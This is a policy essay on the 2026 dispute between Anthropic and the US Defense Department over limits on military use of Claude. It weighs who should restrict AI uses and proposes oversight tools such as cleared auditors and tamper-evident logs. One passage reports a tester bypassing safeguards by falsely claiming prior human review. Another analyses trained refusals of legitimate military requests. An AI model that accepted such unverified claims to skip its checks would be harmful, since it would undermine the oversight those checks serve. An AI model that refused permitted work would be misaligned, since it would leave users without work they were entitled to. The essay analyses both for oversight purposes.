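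Anthropic's refusal may have affected the other companies' terms, since it helped create the backlash that led OpenAI to add its surveillance language. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities. Google still accepted the department's terms, signing its own classified agreement days after the employees filed the final version.

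The option to withdraw gave Anthropic less leverage than might be expected. Amodei had offered an orderly exit, but the government set the timetable itself and warned of prosecution if Anthropic was unhelpful. The company could not switch off the installed copies, so it could not have pressured the government by leaving suddenly. The department's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some bargaining power before the deadline, but that power shrank as workloads moved to rivals.

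Anthropic gained no new way to see how the military used Claude, and asking about it hurt the company. Michael's memorandum included the executive's question about an operation, and the D.C. majority cited the resulting dispute as a reason to doubt the model. A company lawyer who reads that opinion might also worry about training refusals into a government model, because a court has now accepted such refusals as evidence of a security risk.

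Several things about this case may not apply to the next one. Anthropic had a large commercial business and could afford to lose a customer and pay for two lawsuits. It filed to sell shares to the public in October, so the exclusion had not ruined it. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have signed. The dispute also took place during a war, with an administration openly hostile to the company's politics. Another government might simply have let the contract lapse.

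The outcome might have been different if Anthropic had refused less publicly. Lin thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have made a deal with Anthropic once it had punished the company in public, which suggests that the publicity did more damage than the restrictions. But the D.C. majority's account suggests that any supplier who refused the term would have risked exclusion. As far as anyone outside the department knows, no other company has refused the same term in private, so there is no case to compare with Anthropic's.

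## Whether company staff should have a say in military uses

The courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that restricts its product. Whether a supplier should restrict its product at all is a separate question, and people who argue about it often have different kinds of restriction in mind. A company can state what its product can't do safely, decline to sell it for some purpose, or stop a customer in the middle of an operation. An argument against one of these may not apply to the others.

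### Who decides on the use of force

The main argument against giving company staff a say is that officials who answer to voters should decide when and how a country uses force. A supplier that restricts its product takes over part of that decision, though nobody elected its staff. On this view, military suppliers should accept every lawful use.

Thayer wrote that a company can't make itself part of the military's systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations". O'Neill (2026), his colleague at the America First Policy Institute, said in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that operational control can't rest with a "private permission structure". President Trump and Defence Secretary Hegseth made the same case more angrily in posts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced. Trump accused Anthropic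 of trying to make the department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and Hegseth said the company wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations.

Anthropic accepts that officials should make these decisions. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that no private company should be involved in operational decision-making. Most of this work is secret, and voters can't judge officials for things they never hear about. But company staff would be deciding under the same secrecy, and voters have even less power over them. Secrecy is a better reason to have cleared legislators and inspectors examine the work than to let a supplier control it.

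The accountability argument is weaker when applied to domestic surveillance. Officials who can track their critics on a large scale may become harder to vote out, so anyone who values democratic control has a reason to worry about that use. Defenders would answer that Congress and the courts should prevent such abuses, which is a good answer as long as those bodies find out in time.

The claim that a restriction takes a decision away from officials is weaker, because officials agree to the restriction when they sign the contract, and they still command the military after accepting a limit on how it uses one product. According to Anthropic, the department had known about both restrictions and accepted them for more than a year, and it could have bought a different product.

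The institute replies that this consent means less once the military depends on the supplier. O'Neill argued that when a company becomes "materially intertwined" with national security operations, the government may treat its conditions as a serious supply chain concern. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic itself cited department officials in its brief who called Claude "far and away the best" model, and a customer who believes that can't easily switch suppliers. But the department had chosen to rely so heavily on one model, and within a few months it had agreements with several other suppliers.

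Even if officials should decide on the use of force, and a company's restrictions do limit them, it doesn't follow that the company must supply a tool for every lawful purpose. Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to sell to the government at all, so his objection to selling on conditions must be that conditions do some harm that a complete refusal would not. He identifies an operational harm, which is that a supplier able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

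### A tool that may refuse in combat

Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, said on a podcast that Anthropic's question to Palantir after the raid that captured Maduro made him wonder what would happen if the software went down or "some refusal happened for the next fight" and left troops in danger, according to Fortune (2026). On the same podcast, which SecurityWeek also covered, he said he needed a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle" as the military gives more autonomy to swarms of drones and other machines.

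Michael's worry combines several different failures. Any software can go down, regardless of its maker's views on war. A usage policy is only a contract term, so it can't stop a model that is already running. The strongest part of his argument concerns refusals trained into the model, which can stop it from doing a task while it is in use.

The department tests models before it uses them, but a test can miss rare refusals. If a model wrongly refused one in every 2,000 legitimate military prompts, at random, a test of 1,000 prompts would have about a 61% chance of finding no refusals. A headquarters that then sent 500 prompts during an operation would have about a 22% chance of getting at least one. Real refusals probably cluster around certain subjects, so an unusual mission could trigger many more.

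Removing the refusals wouldn't necessarily make the troops safer. An officer who gets a refusal knows immediately that the tool has failed and can ask a colleague or use another program, but may not notice when an answer is wrong. If the model refuses a task it does badly, the refusal may protect the troops Michael is worried about. Even an obvious failure can be fatal when an officer has only seconds to act, but that is also a reason not to give a language model a job for which there is no backup.

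Michael told DefenseScoop, "We need the guardrails tuned for military applications". He objects to suppliers setting the rules, but he has not asked for a model without safeguards. A developer could largely meet his demand for tuned guardrails, without agreeing to every lawful use, by telling the department which requests its model refuses and helping to test the model on realistic missions.

Some trained behaviour is hard to list. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. General principles can guide a model in situations its developers never thought of, but they make it harder to tell a commander in advance what the model will do.

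### The argument from reliability

The developers' best argument for having a say is that they know from testing how their models fail. They know that some military uses demand more than the models can reliably do, so they should be able to exclude those uses.

Anthropic relied mainly on this argument for its restriction on autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, are vital to defending democracy, and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. He said the company had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026) similarly interprets the company's safeguards as an attempt to keep such systems within safe technical limits, not as a denial that they could be useful.

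Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI agreed, in a brief supporting Anthropic, that today's best AI systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026). They work for Anthropic's competitors, so commercial loyalty doesn't explain their view. But they were writing in a personal capacity, and a court brief can't substitute for test results.

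The department could object that developers know only part of what matters. Anthropic knows how Claude behaves in its own tests, but it can't see the department's prompts. The department knows how serious a mistake would be on a particular mission and what it would have to use in place of the model. If a model misidentifies 5% of vehicles and tired soldiers misidentify 8%, a developer that withholds the model because of its error rate might cause more mistakes.

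The developer's evidence still has value despite this objection, but the objection affects what kind of limit the evidence can justify. A developer could publish the conditions under which its model fails and revise the limit when the department produces better results. It would struggle to justify a permanent ban on grounds of reliability, because the next model might be reliable enough.

### Where the law has fallen behind

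Anthropic's argument for banning mass surveillance is that the law lags behind AI. Its main example is the records that agencies can buy without a warrant. Amodei wrote that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged that buying these records raises privacy concerns, and that members of both parties in Congress have opposed the practice. Unreliability would be a poor reason for a ban, since a model might do mass surveillance very well.

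An article in Tech Policy Press objected to the claim that the law lags behind AI, pointing out that "a war crime committed using AI is still a war crime." This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI falls outside existing law, but it doesn't help much with purchased records, because existing law covers those purchases and often allows them.

A better objection from supporters of the Pentagon's position is that Congress may have left the practice legal on purpose. Members of both parties oppose it, but that does not mean a majority would vote for a ban. A company that forbids what Congress has declined to forbid could seem to be making law itself.

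But a company's ban covers only its own product. It doesn't make the surveillance illegal, and the department can use another model. The objection would be much stronger if every leading developer adopted the same ban, because the department might then have no alternative and the companies could gain real power over public policy.

Anthropic can also rely on the ordinary freedom not to sell. In its brief, the company said that if it and the department can't agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together". In a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, a group of former senior national security officials similarly argued that the government may choose a different product but may not punish Anthropic for conscientious beliefs about the dangers of its own technology.

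This freedom has limits, particularly in wartime. If the president used the Defense Production Act against a developer, the order would at least rest on a law that elected legislators passed.

Former military leaders also supported Anthropic in court, but they did not ask for companies to have a role in operations. The group of 22 included former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy (Newsday, 2026). They argued that the government was misusing its national security powers to retaliate against a company. They also warned that this could harm military readiness by damaging partnerships with technology firms (Lima-Strong and Hendrix). Their brief is good evidence that experienced commanders can tolerate a supplier that refuses some requests, but not that they want a supplier to supervise them.

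### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute disagrees with both sides of this dispute, which assume that a company's safeguards are for the company and its customer to negotiate. She told The Intercept that it was worrying to see private corporations making "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". Her concern covered both the targets a model recommends and the guardrails that constrain a state's military.

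Her objection applies whether a company tightens its safeguards or loosens them. Engineers who train a model to refuse certain targeting questions are judging how an army should fight, and if they remove those refusals at the army's request, they are helping to decide how much a suggestion is checked before a strike. The laws of war require states to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions in attack, and a supplier's safeguards don't excuse a government that fails to do so.

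The Irish Times' *Should decisions about whether AI can be used in war be left* (2026) welcomed Anthropic's attempt to live up to its corporate responsibility but argued that individual companies should not be the ones to decide. The Tech Policy Press article held that neither Anthropic nor the Trump administration should be the arbiter. The America First Policy Institute, by contrast, would leave the decision to the department rather than the company.

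Khlaaf also challenges Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. She argues that if Claude is too unreliable to run such a weapon, it is too unreliable to advise a person who fires a weapon. The person may just trust the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. She says that generative AI systems are often only about 50% accurate and can't be expected to handle new situations in war.

One accuracy figure isn't enough to settle this, because error rates vary enormously between tasks and models, and human review can greatly reduce the errors that remain. Suppose a model suggests 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors would leave 10 wrong targets. If they were rushed and caught only 20%, they would leave 40. Anthropic's distinction is therefore defensible when people have time and independent information, but it means much less when they approve targets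 quickly. In a brief supporting neither side, four civil and digital rights groups argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude already gives people too little time to judge whether targets are lawful.

Developers can't avoid making some of these choices, which is a problem for Khlaaf's broader objection. Any training gives a model some tendency to answer or refuse, so developers have no neutral version to hand over. If the department asks for fewer refusals, the company has to agree or decline, and either answer affects how the military fights.

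Khlaaf could reply that the state should set the standard and take responsibility for it, or not use the model. That seems right in the long term, and it would need public bodies able to do the work. In the meantime, a company could at least insist that the department put each requested change in writing, with a named official responsible for it. The company would still be involved, but an investigator could later find out who made the decision.

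### Flight limits, execution drugs and a service that goes dark

Three cases from outside AI help to show what kind of say a company might have.

An aircraft maker publishes limits on speed, weight and how sharply a plane can turn. Its engineers base these on calculations and test flights, and the limits are the same whether the plane is carrying food or bombs. An air force can run its own tests, and a pilot may decide to risk exceeding a limit to avoid being hit by a missile. A product limit of this kind leaves officials free to choose the mission, so the accountability argument hardly applies to it. The operational argument supports publishing the limit, because a pilot is safer knowing what the plane can't do.

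Anthropic's weapons restriction has the same kind of reason behind it, but the aircraft maker only warns the customer, whereas Anthropic made the customer promise to observe the limit. If Anthropic had treated the restriction purely as a product limit, it would have told the department that Claude is unreliable at autonomous targeting, given the evidence, and left the department responsible if it went ahead. Anthropic could answer that much of the risk would fall on civilians who, unlike the pilot, had not accepted it. That is a good reason to go beyond a warning, but it is moral rather than technical.

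Several drug makers have refused to supply American prisons with drugs for executions. They object to the purpose, which elected officials have approved, and don't dispute that the drugs work. Refusing to sell can affect public policy, since some states have had to delay executions or look for other drugs and methods, but the state keeps the power to carry them out.

If the accountability argument required suppliers to accept every lawful use, it would require these companies to sell. Thayer doesn't go that far, because he allows a company to turn down government business. Anthropic is more like a company that sells an anaesthetic to a prison hospital on the condition that nobody uses it for executions. The prison gets most of what it needs, and the company doesn't run the prison. The condition would be more troubling if no other anaesthetic existed, or if the company could cut off the supply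 during an operation.

In the last case, a company provides satellite communications to soldiers. During a raid, its executives learn the target, disapprove and switch off the service. The soldiers are already on the ground and have no time to find a replacement. This is an operational veto, and both the accountability argument and the danger to troops count heavily against it. The company can't justify it by its freedom to decline, because it had already agreed to provide the service and people were relying on it.

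If the company discovered that its service was sending soldiers false positions, it would have an urgent duty to tell them, but the commander would usually be in a better position to decide whether a shutdown would be better than a faulty service. By contrast, staff who knew about a plainly criminal operation, such as a massacre of civilians, would have a strong moral case for refusing to help, because everybody involved has a duty not to take part in a crime. However, company staff would rarely have enough information to be sure that an operation was criminal.

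| Argument | Product limit | Refusal to sell for a use | Operational veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials should decide on force | Little force against it | Weak, unless there is no other supplier | Strong against it |
| A refusal could endanger troops | Against hidden or unpredictable limits only | Weak before troops depend on the product | Strong against it |
| Developers know how models fail | Strong support | Supports it only where the model is unreliable | Supports a warning, rarely a shutdown |
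| The law lags behind AI | Irrelevant | Some support | Very little support |
| Anyone may decline to sell | Irrelevant | Strong support | No support once others rely on the service |
| States should settle these matters (Khlaaf) | The state should test and set the limit | The state shouldn't depend on it | Against it |

### When a restriction turns into a veto

Anthropic's two restrictions are partly a limit on the product and partly a refusal to sell it for certain uses. Amodei said they concern "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions, and the company had no technical means of stopping a running model. Given these facts, "private veto" is a poor description of the restrictions.

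The best objection to Amodei's distinction is that somebody has to apply a general category to a particular mission. Even if a contract's restriction on "lethal autonomous warfare" looks clear, an officer may need to know during an operation whether it covers a certain drone. If the officer has to ask the company, the company decides whether the mission can use the tool by how it interprets the contract. The real-time calls for exceptions that Michael described would have worked this way, and if nobody had answered the phone, the effect would have been the same as a refusal.

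The company and the department could avoid this by agreeing on exceptions beforehand and letting the department interpret the terms during an operation. The company could challenge the interpretation afterwards and decline to renew the contract. It would give up the chance to prevent a particular misuse, which is a serious loss if the misuse kills people, but it would also remove the strongest reason for treating its restrictions as a threat.

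Asking about a past operation is a much smaller step than either of these. Michael saw Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid as an attempt "to get classified information", according to Pirate Wires. A supplier may have no right to an answer, but asking is different from seeking control over operations. An aircraft maker, for example, would normally want to know how its plane had performed in combat.

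Who in the company should decide depends on the reason for the restriction. Safety researchers have the best claim to set product limits, because they ran the tests. Company leaders should decide whether to refuse a sale on moral grounds, because they are responsible for the company's contracts, and researchers' expertise in model failures gives them no special authority over that decision. Executives may be tempted to present a moral objection as a technical one, since the department is more likely to accept a test result than a moral argument. Researchers should resist this, because the department may stop believing their real warnings if it catches them exaggerating.

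## Proposals for making the limits checkable

The strength of a safety researcher's warning about a classified use depends on the evidence behind it, most of which is on the government's network. Some officials can already read that evidence, but their job is to enforce the government's own rules, which don't include a company's usage terms.

### Reviews of autonomous weapons

The most detailed check inside the department is the review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain that three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development begins. Three officials, including two of the original three, must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these steps for an "urgent military need".

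The reviewers can block a weapon, but they judge a type of weapon and don't follow what operators later do with it. They also have no list of forbidden weapons. When the department issued the current edition of the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, then director of the department's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The reviewers could therefore approve a weapon that Anthropic's terms rule out. OpenAI's contract cites the directive's testing standard, so a reviewer who enforced that standard would incidentally also enforce one of OpenAI's clauses.

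These reviewers may never see a language model that suggests targets to an officer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that picks targets should itself count as a weapon system, and that this would need a new definition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change" and that the department had relied heavily on such systems to plan strikes in Iran.

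Outsiders learn little about the reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Congress receives more information. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, it must also notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the system, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department doesn't have to send another notice if a waiver runs longer than expected.

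The update to the directive that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by early September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. Meanwhile, the department's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and a smaller staff would probably test fewer systems or test them less thoroughly.

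### Inspectors general and congressional committees

The department's inspector general can examine how people used a system. The office's cleared investigators can demand prompts, logs and the legal memos behind a project, none of which a company can demand. They could compare a unit's searches with the limits in OpenAI's contract, but nothing requires them to, and when they audit contracts they usually check whether the supplier delivered what the government paid for.

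Inspectors general have limited independence. The secretary of defence can cite national security to halt an inquiry by the department's inspector general into sensitive operations or intelligence, though he must give Congress his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate anyone. A successor might hesitate to open an inquiry that the White House would dislike.

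The House and Senate intelligence committees can read secret material too, and the law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. According to Lawfare, the fiscal 2026 act also requires each intelligence agency to track the efficacy, safety and accountability of its AI, which could give the committees regular evidence about how models perform. The armed services committees oversee most of the department's military operations, so they would be more likely to hear about a breach of OpenAI's terms by an army command.

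Members of congressional oversight committees can hold hearings, demand documents and cut funding. But they depend heavily on what agencies choose to tell them, and a few dozen staff can't read everything a military chatbot writes each day. A member who found a breach generally couldn't describe it to the company's uncleared safety team.

### The rules that replaced Biden's

The June memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The guidance listed prohibited uses, including tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, and an official could have checked a project against that list. The new memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law and protecting civil liberties, which leaves more to their judgement.

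The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as including "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system". If agencies take that seriously, they will build the logs and alerts needed to check whether usage terms are being followed. But the officials running the system would hold them, and the memorandum gives companies no right to see them. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and some of its detail belongs in a classified annex.

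*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments by two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum sets a precise standard for safe systems but leaves open who decides what counts as unlawful surveillance. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He doubts whether this administration will carry out what it wrote, and notes that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks on their power.

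Another part of the fiscal 2026 act may matter more to a safety team. It requires the department to form a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models and a process for reviewing and approving particular uses. A company that wanted its limits applied before a project began could ask the department to make them part of that approval. But the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. These are systems with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful model that 40 analysts use could fall outside the mandatory assessments.

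### Testing a model is not monitoring its use

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, often before release. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Companies sometimes give it versions with weaker safeguards so that its staff can look for dangerous abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

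The centre found that a user could get past some of Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. A tester can find such a flaw, but only someone with the logs can find out whether an analyst on a classified network has made that claim and whether it was true.

The centre gives the companies evidence they can use to decide whether a model is fit to supply, but it does not let them see or control what a customer does. As of May, the centre was also fragile because the agreements were voluntary, it had no permanent basis in law, and White House officials had pushed out its director after four days over his ties to Anthropic.

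### What a statute would change

A contract for "all lawful uses" takes its limits from the law. If Congress bans a use, the contract no longer permits it, even without renegotiation.

If Congress barred the department from searching Americans' bought location records without a warrant, the ban would apply to the counterintelligence unit that searches such records for 400,000 phones, whichever company's model it used. Google's contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", which seems to cover the search today but wouldn't once the law took effect, even though Google never asked for the limit. The unit also couldn't avoid the ban by switching to xAI's model, as it could if only Anthropic objected. A department lawyer would have a plain rule to apply, an inspector general would have a standard to investigate against, and a cleared researcher who saw the search could report a violation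 of law through the whistleblower channels.

The companies still could not see the search. A statute gives power to those who already have the information, so it helps the department's lawyers and inspectors much more than it helps a company's safety team.

A law on weapons could also strengthen terms that now restrict little. A statute requiring "human control" would turn OpenAI's conditional weapons clause into a firm limit. One requiring only "appropriate levels of human judgment" might not, since the department could argue that judgment isn't control.

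Congress is slow to amend statutes, though, and a rule written for this year's models may be wrong for later ones. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. Basumallik and colleagues suggest having the statutes expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them. That seems sensible for weapons, where the case for a ban rests largely on reliability, but less so for surveillance.

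### The bills of 2026

Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in the spring. Liang lists proposals from Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, and one from Senator Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. A proposal from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed got furthest. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted it into the committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation act, and the committee finished that draft on 10 June.

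The Senate text would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and list what a system needs to meet that standard. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and shut it down, and it must have a fail-safe that allows manual control. OpenAI could argue that this last requirement amounts to human control and triggers its clause. The department could answer that a weapon with an off switch satisfies the statute even if nobody uses it.

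The record-keeping provisions are the most useful part of the draft for anyone who wants to check a use afterwards. Weapons would have to store the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the department would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A developer that could read even a sanitised entry might learn that its model had mistaken a school for a barracks. Liang mentions no right of access for suppliers, so a safety team that wants one would do well to ask for it in the contract.

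The draft would also prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It is weaker on domestic surveillance, where Liang found it less specific than the other Democratic proposals. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June mentioned AI used to track and profile people, but only where the activity implicates the Fourth Amendment or federal privacy law. That wording might not cover purchased records, the gap that had worried Anthropic.

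The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the department's discretion. It would give officials a year to update their policy. It would also require procedures that identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force, so that an investigator could at least find out whom to question.

In April, Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was asking for a "five-second rule" to give a person at least a few seconds to consider a strike. An auditor could check compliance from two timestamps. But an officer could let five seconds pass without thinking about the strike, and a crew defending a ship against missiles may not have that long.

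By 15 October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In a memo of 30 November, Pentagon officials setting up a new command for autonomous warfare wrote that if legislation did not arrive, the defence secretary could delegate existing authorities instead, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, and the Senate's weapons rules could still be changed or dropped in the final negotiations.

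### A cleared board that can pause a use

None of this lets company staff see what happens on the network, but a contract could. The most direct design is a small review board inside the company, with perhaps two safety researchers, a lawyer and a director, all with security clearances. The contract would list reviewing the logs among the company's tasks, because otherwise the board members would have no "need to know" under the clearance rules.

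The board would also need a power narrow enough for a military customer to accept. It might be able to suspend one category of request, such as bulk searches of location data, for 72 hours while the department explains the legal basis. The department could override the suspension with a written order signed by a named official, and the power would not apply to operations already under way. The board couldn't stop a determined customer, but it would learn of the use.

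The obvious obstacle is the June memorandum's rule that no company may be able to "prevent use of" a system. A company could argue that a pause written into the contract has the government's knowledge and approval in advance. The department might not agree, and after the D.C. Circuit's decision it could describe the arrangement as a supply chain risk. The board's members would also be paid by a company that wants the contract renewed, which is a good reason to give them fixed terms and direct access to the directors.

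### Outside auditors and logs that show tampering

A cleared outside auditor would be easier for the department to accept, because the auditor needs no control over the system. Unlike a classifier, an auditor with access to the agency's files could also read the order behind a request and see whose phones the analyst was tracking and why.

The work is feasible if the auditor uses a classifier to choose what to read. On the hypothetical network with 100,000 prompts a day, 10 of them forbidden, an auditor who picked prompts at random would have to read about 30,000 a month to have a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden prompt. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours. If the auditor instead picked from the prompts that the classifier had flagged, reading 300 would give about a 94% chance and take 25 hours. These estimates assume that the auditor recognises a forbidden prompt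 on reading it, and they exclude the time needed to check the agency's files.

An audit is worthless if someone can edit the records first. A standard technique makes such edits visible. The system computes a short code, called a hash, from each log entry combined with the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is a public formula whose result changes completely if a single character of its input changes. Anyone who alters entry 500 therefore changes the hash of every later entry. If a third party receives the last hash each evening, the department can't rewrite that day's log without detection, because the altered log would no longer match that hash.

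The third party could hold hashes of the log entries without ever seeing a prompt. If random characters are added to each entry before hashing, the hash reveals practically nothing about the text, so it could leave the classified network if security officials approved the transfer. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be a better holder than the cloud host, which also wants the department's business. Claude Gov already records a risk score for prompts, so there is data from which to build such a log.

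The method can't detect unrecorded uses. For example, an analyst could use a second copy of the model with logging switched off, or another company's model. Comparing the number of requests a server handled with the number of log entries would catch some gaps, but only on servers the auditor knows about.

### What uncleared directors could read

Most of a company's board members lack clearances, but the board still has to decide whether to renew a contract. A periodic summary could help the board decide without describing any mission. It might give the number of alerts, how many a cleared person reviewed, how many turned out to be breaches, how many stayed open for more than 30 days, and how often the department asked for a looser filter.

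Even totals can be sensitive, because an enemy might infer from a sudden jump in requests that an operation was coming. The department would therefore probably insist on quarterly figures and on approving each report before release. Directors would not learn what a breach involved, but "four confirmed breaches, none corrected" would still be a far better basis for a decision than a newspaper article. They could also draw conclusions from a refusal to release the numbers.

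| Proposal | Power it supplies | Who gets it | Cost to secrecy | Cost to speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 review | Blocking a weapon before use | Senior defence officials | Very low | Months, unless waived |
| Inspector general inquiry | Seeing past use | Government investigators | Low | Low |
| Statutory ban | Blocking a use for every supplier | Congress, then officials and courts | None | High if the ban proves too broad |
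| Commerce Department testing | Evidence for approving a model | Government and developer | Low | Some delay before release |
| Cleared company board | Seeing, and a short pause | Company staff | Moderate | Moderate, lower with an override |
| Cleared outside auditor | Seeing past use | Auditor, with findings to both sides | Moderate | Low |
| Tamper-evident log | Proof that records are intact | Whoever audits | Very low | Very low |
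| Summary for directors | Grounds to renew or withdraw | Company's board | Low, if totals are coarse | None |

The auditor and the log would work best together. I think they are the most realistic pair to ask for because neither lets a company interfere with an operation. The department would still have to accept that an outsider might find it in breach.

### The working group

On 2 March, OpenAI announced a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and department officials, which might take up these designs. OpenAI gave no date for a first meeting, and it is unclear whether the group has met.

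The announcement gave the group no access to logs and no power over contracts, so it could at most make recommendations. Those could still be useful, because a company that asks for an auditor by itself risks looking like the next difficult supplier. If all the companies agreed on a common log format or a standard quarterly summary, none of them would be singled out.
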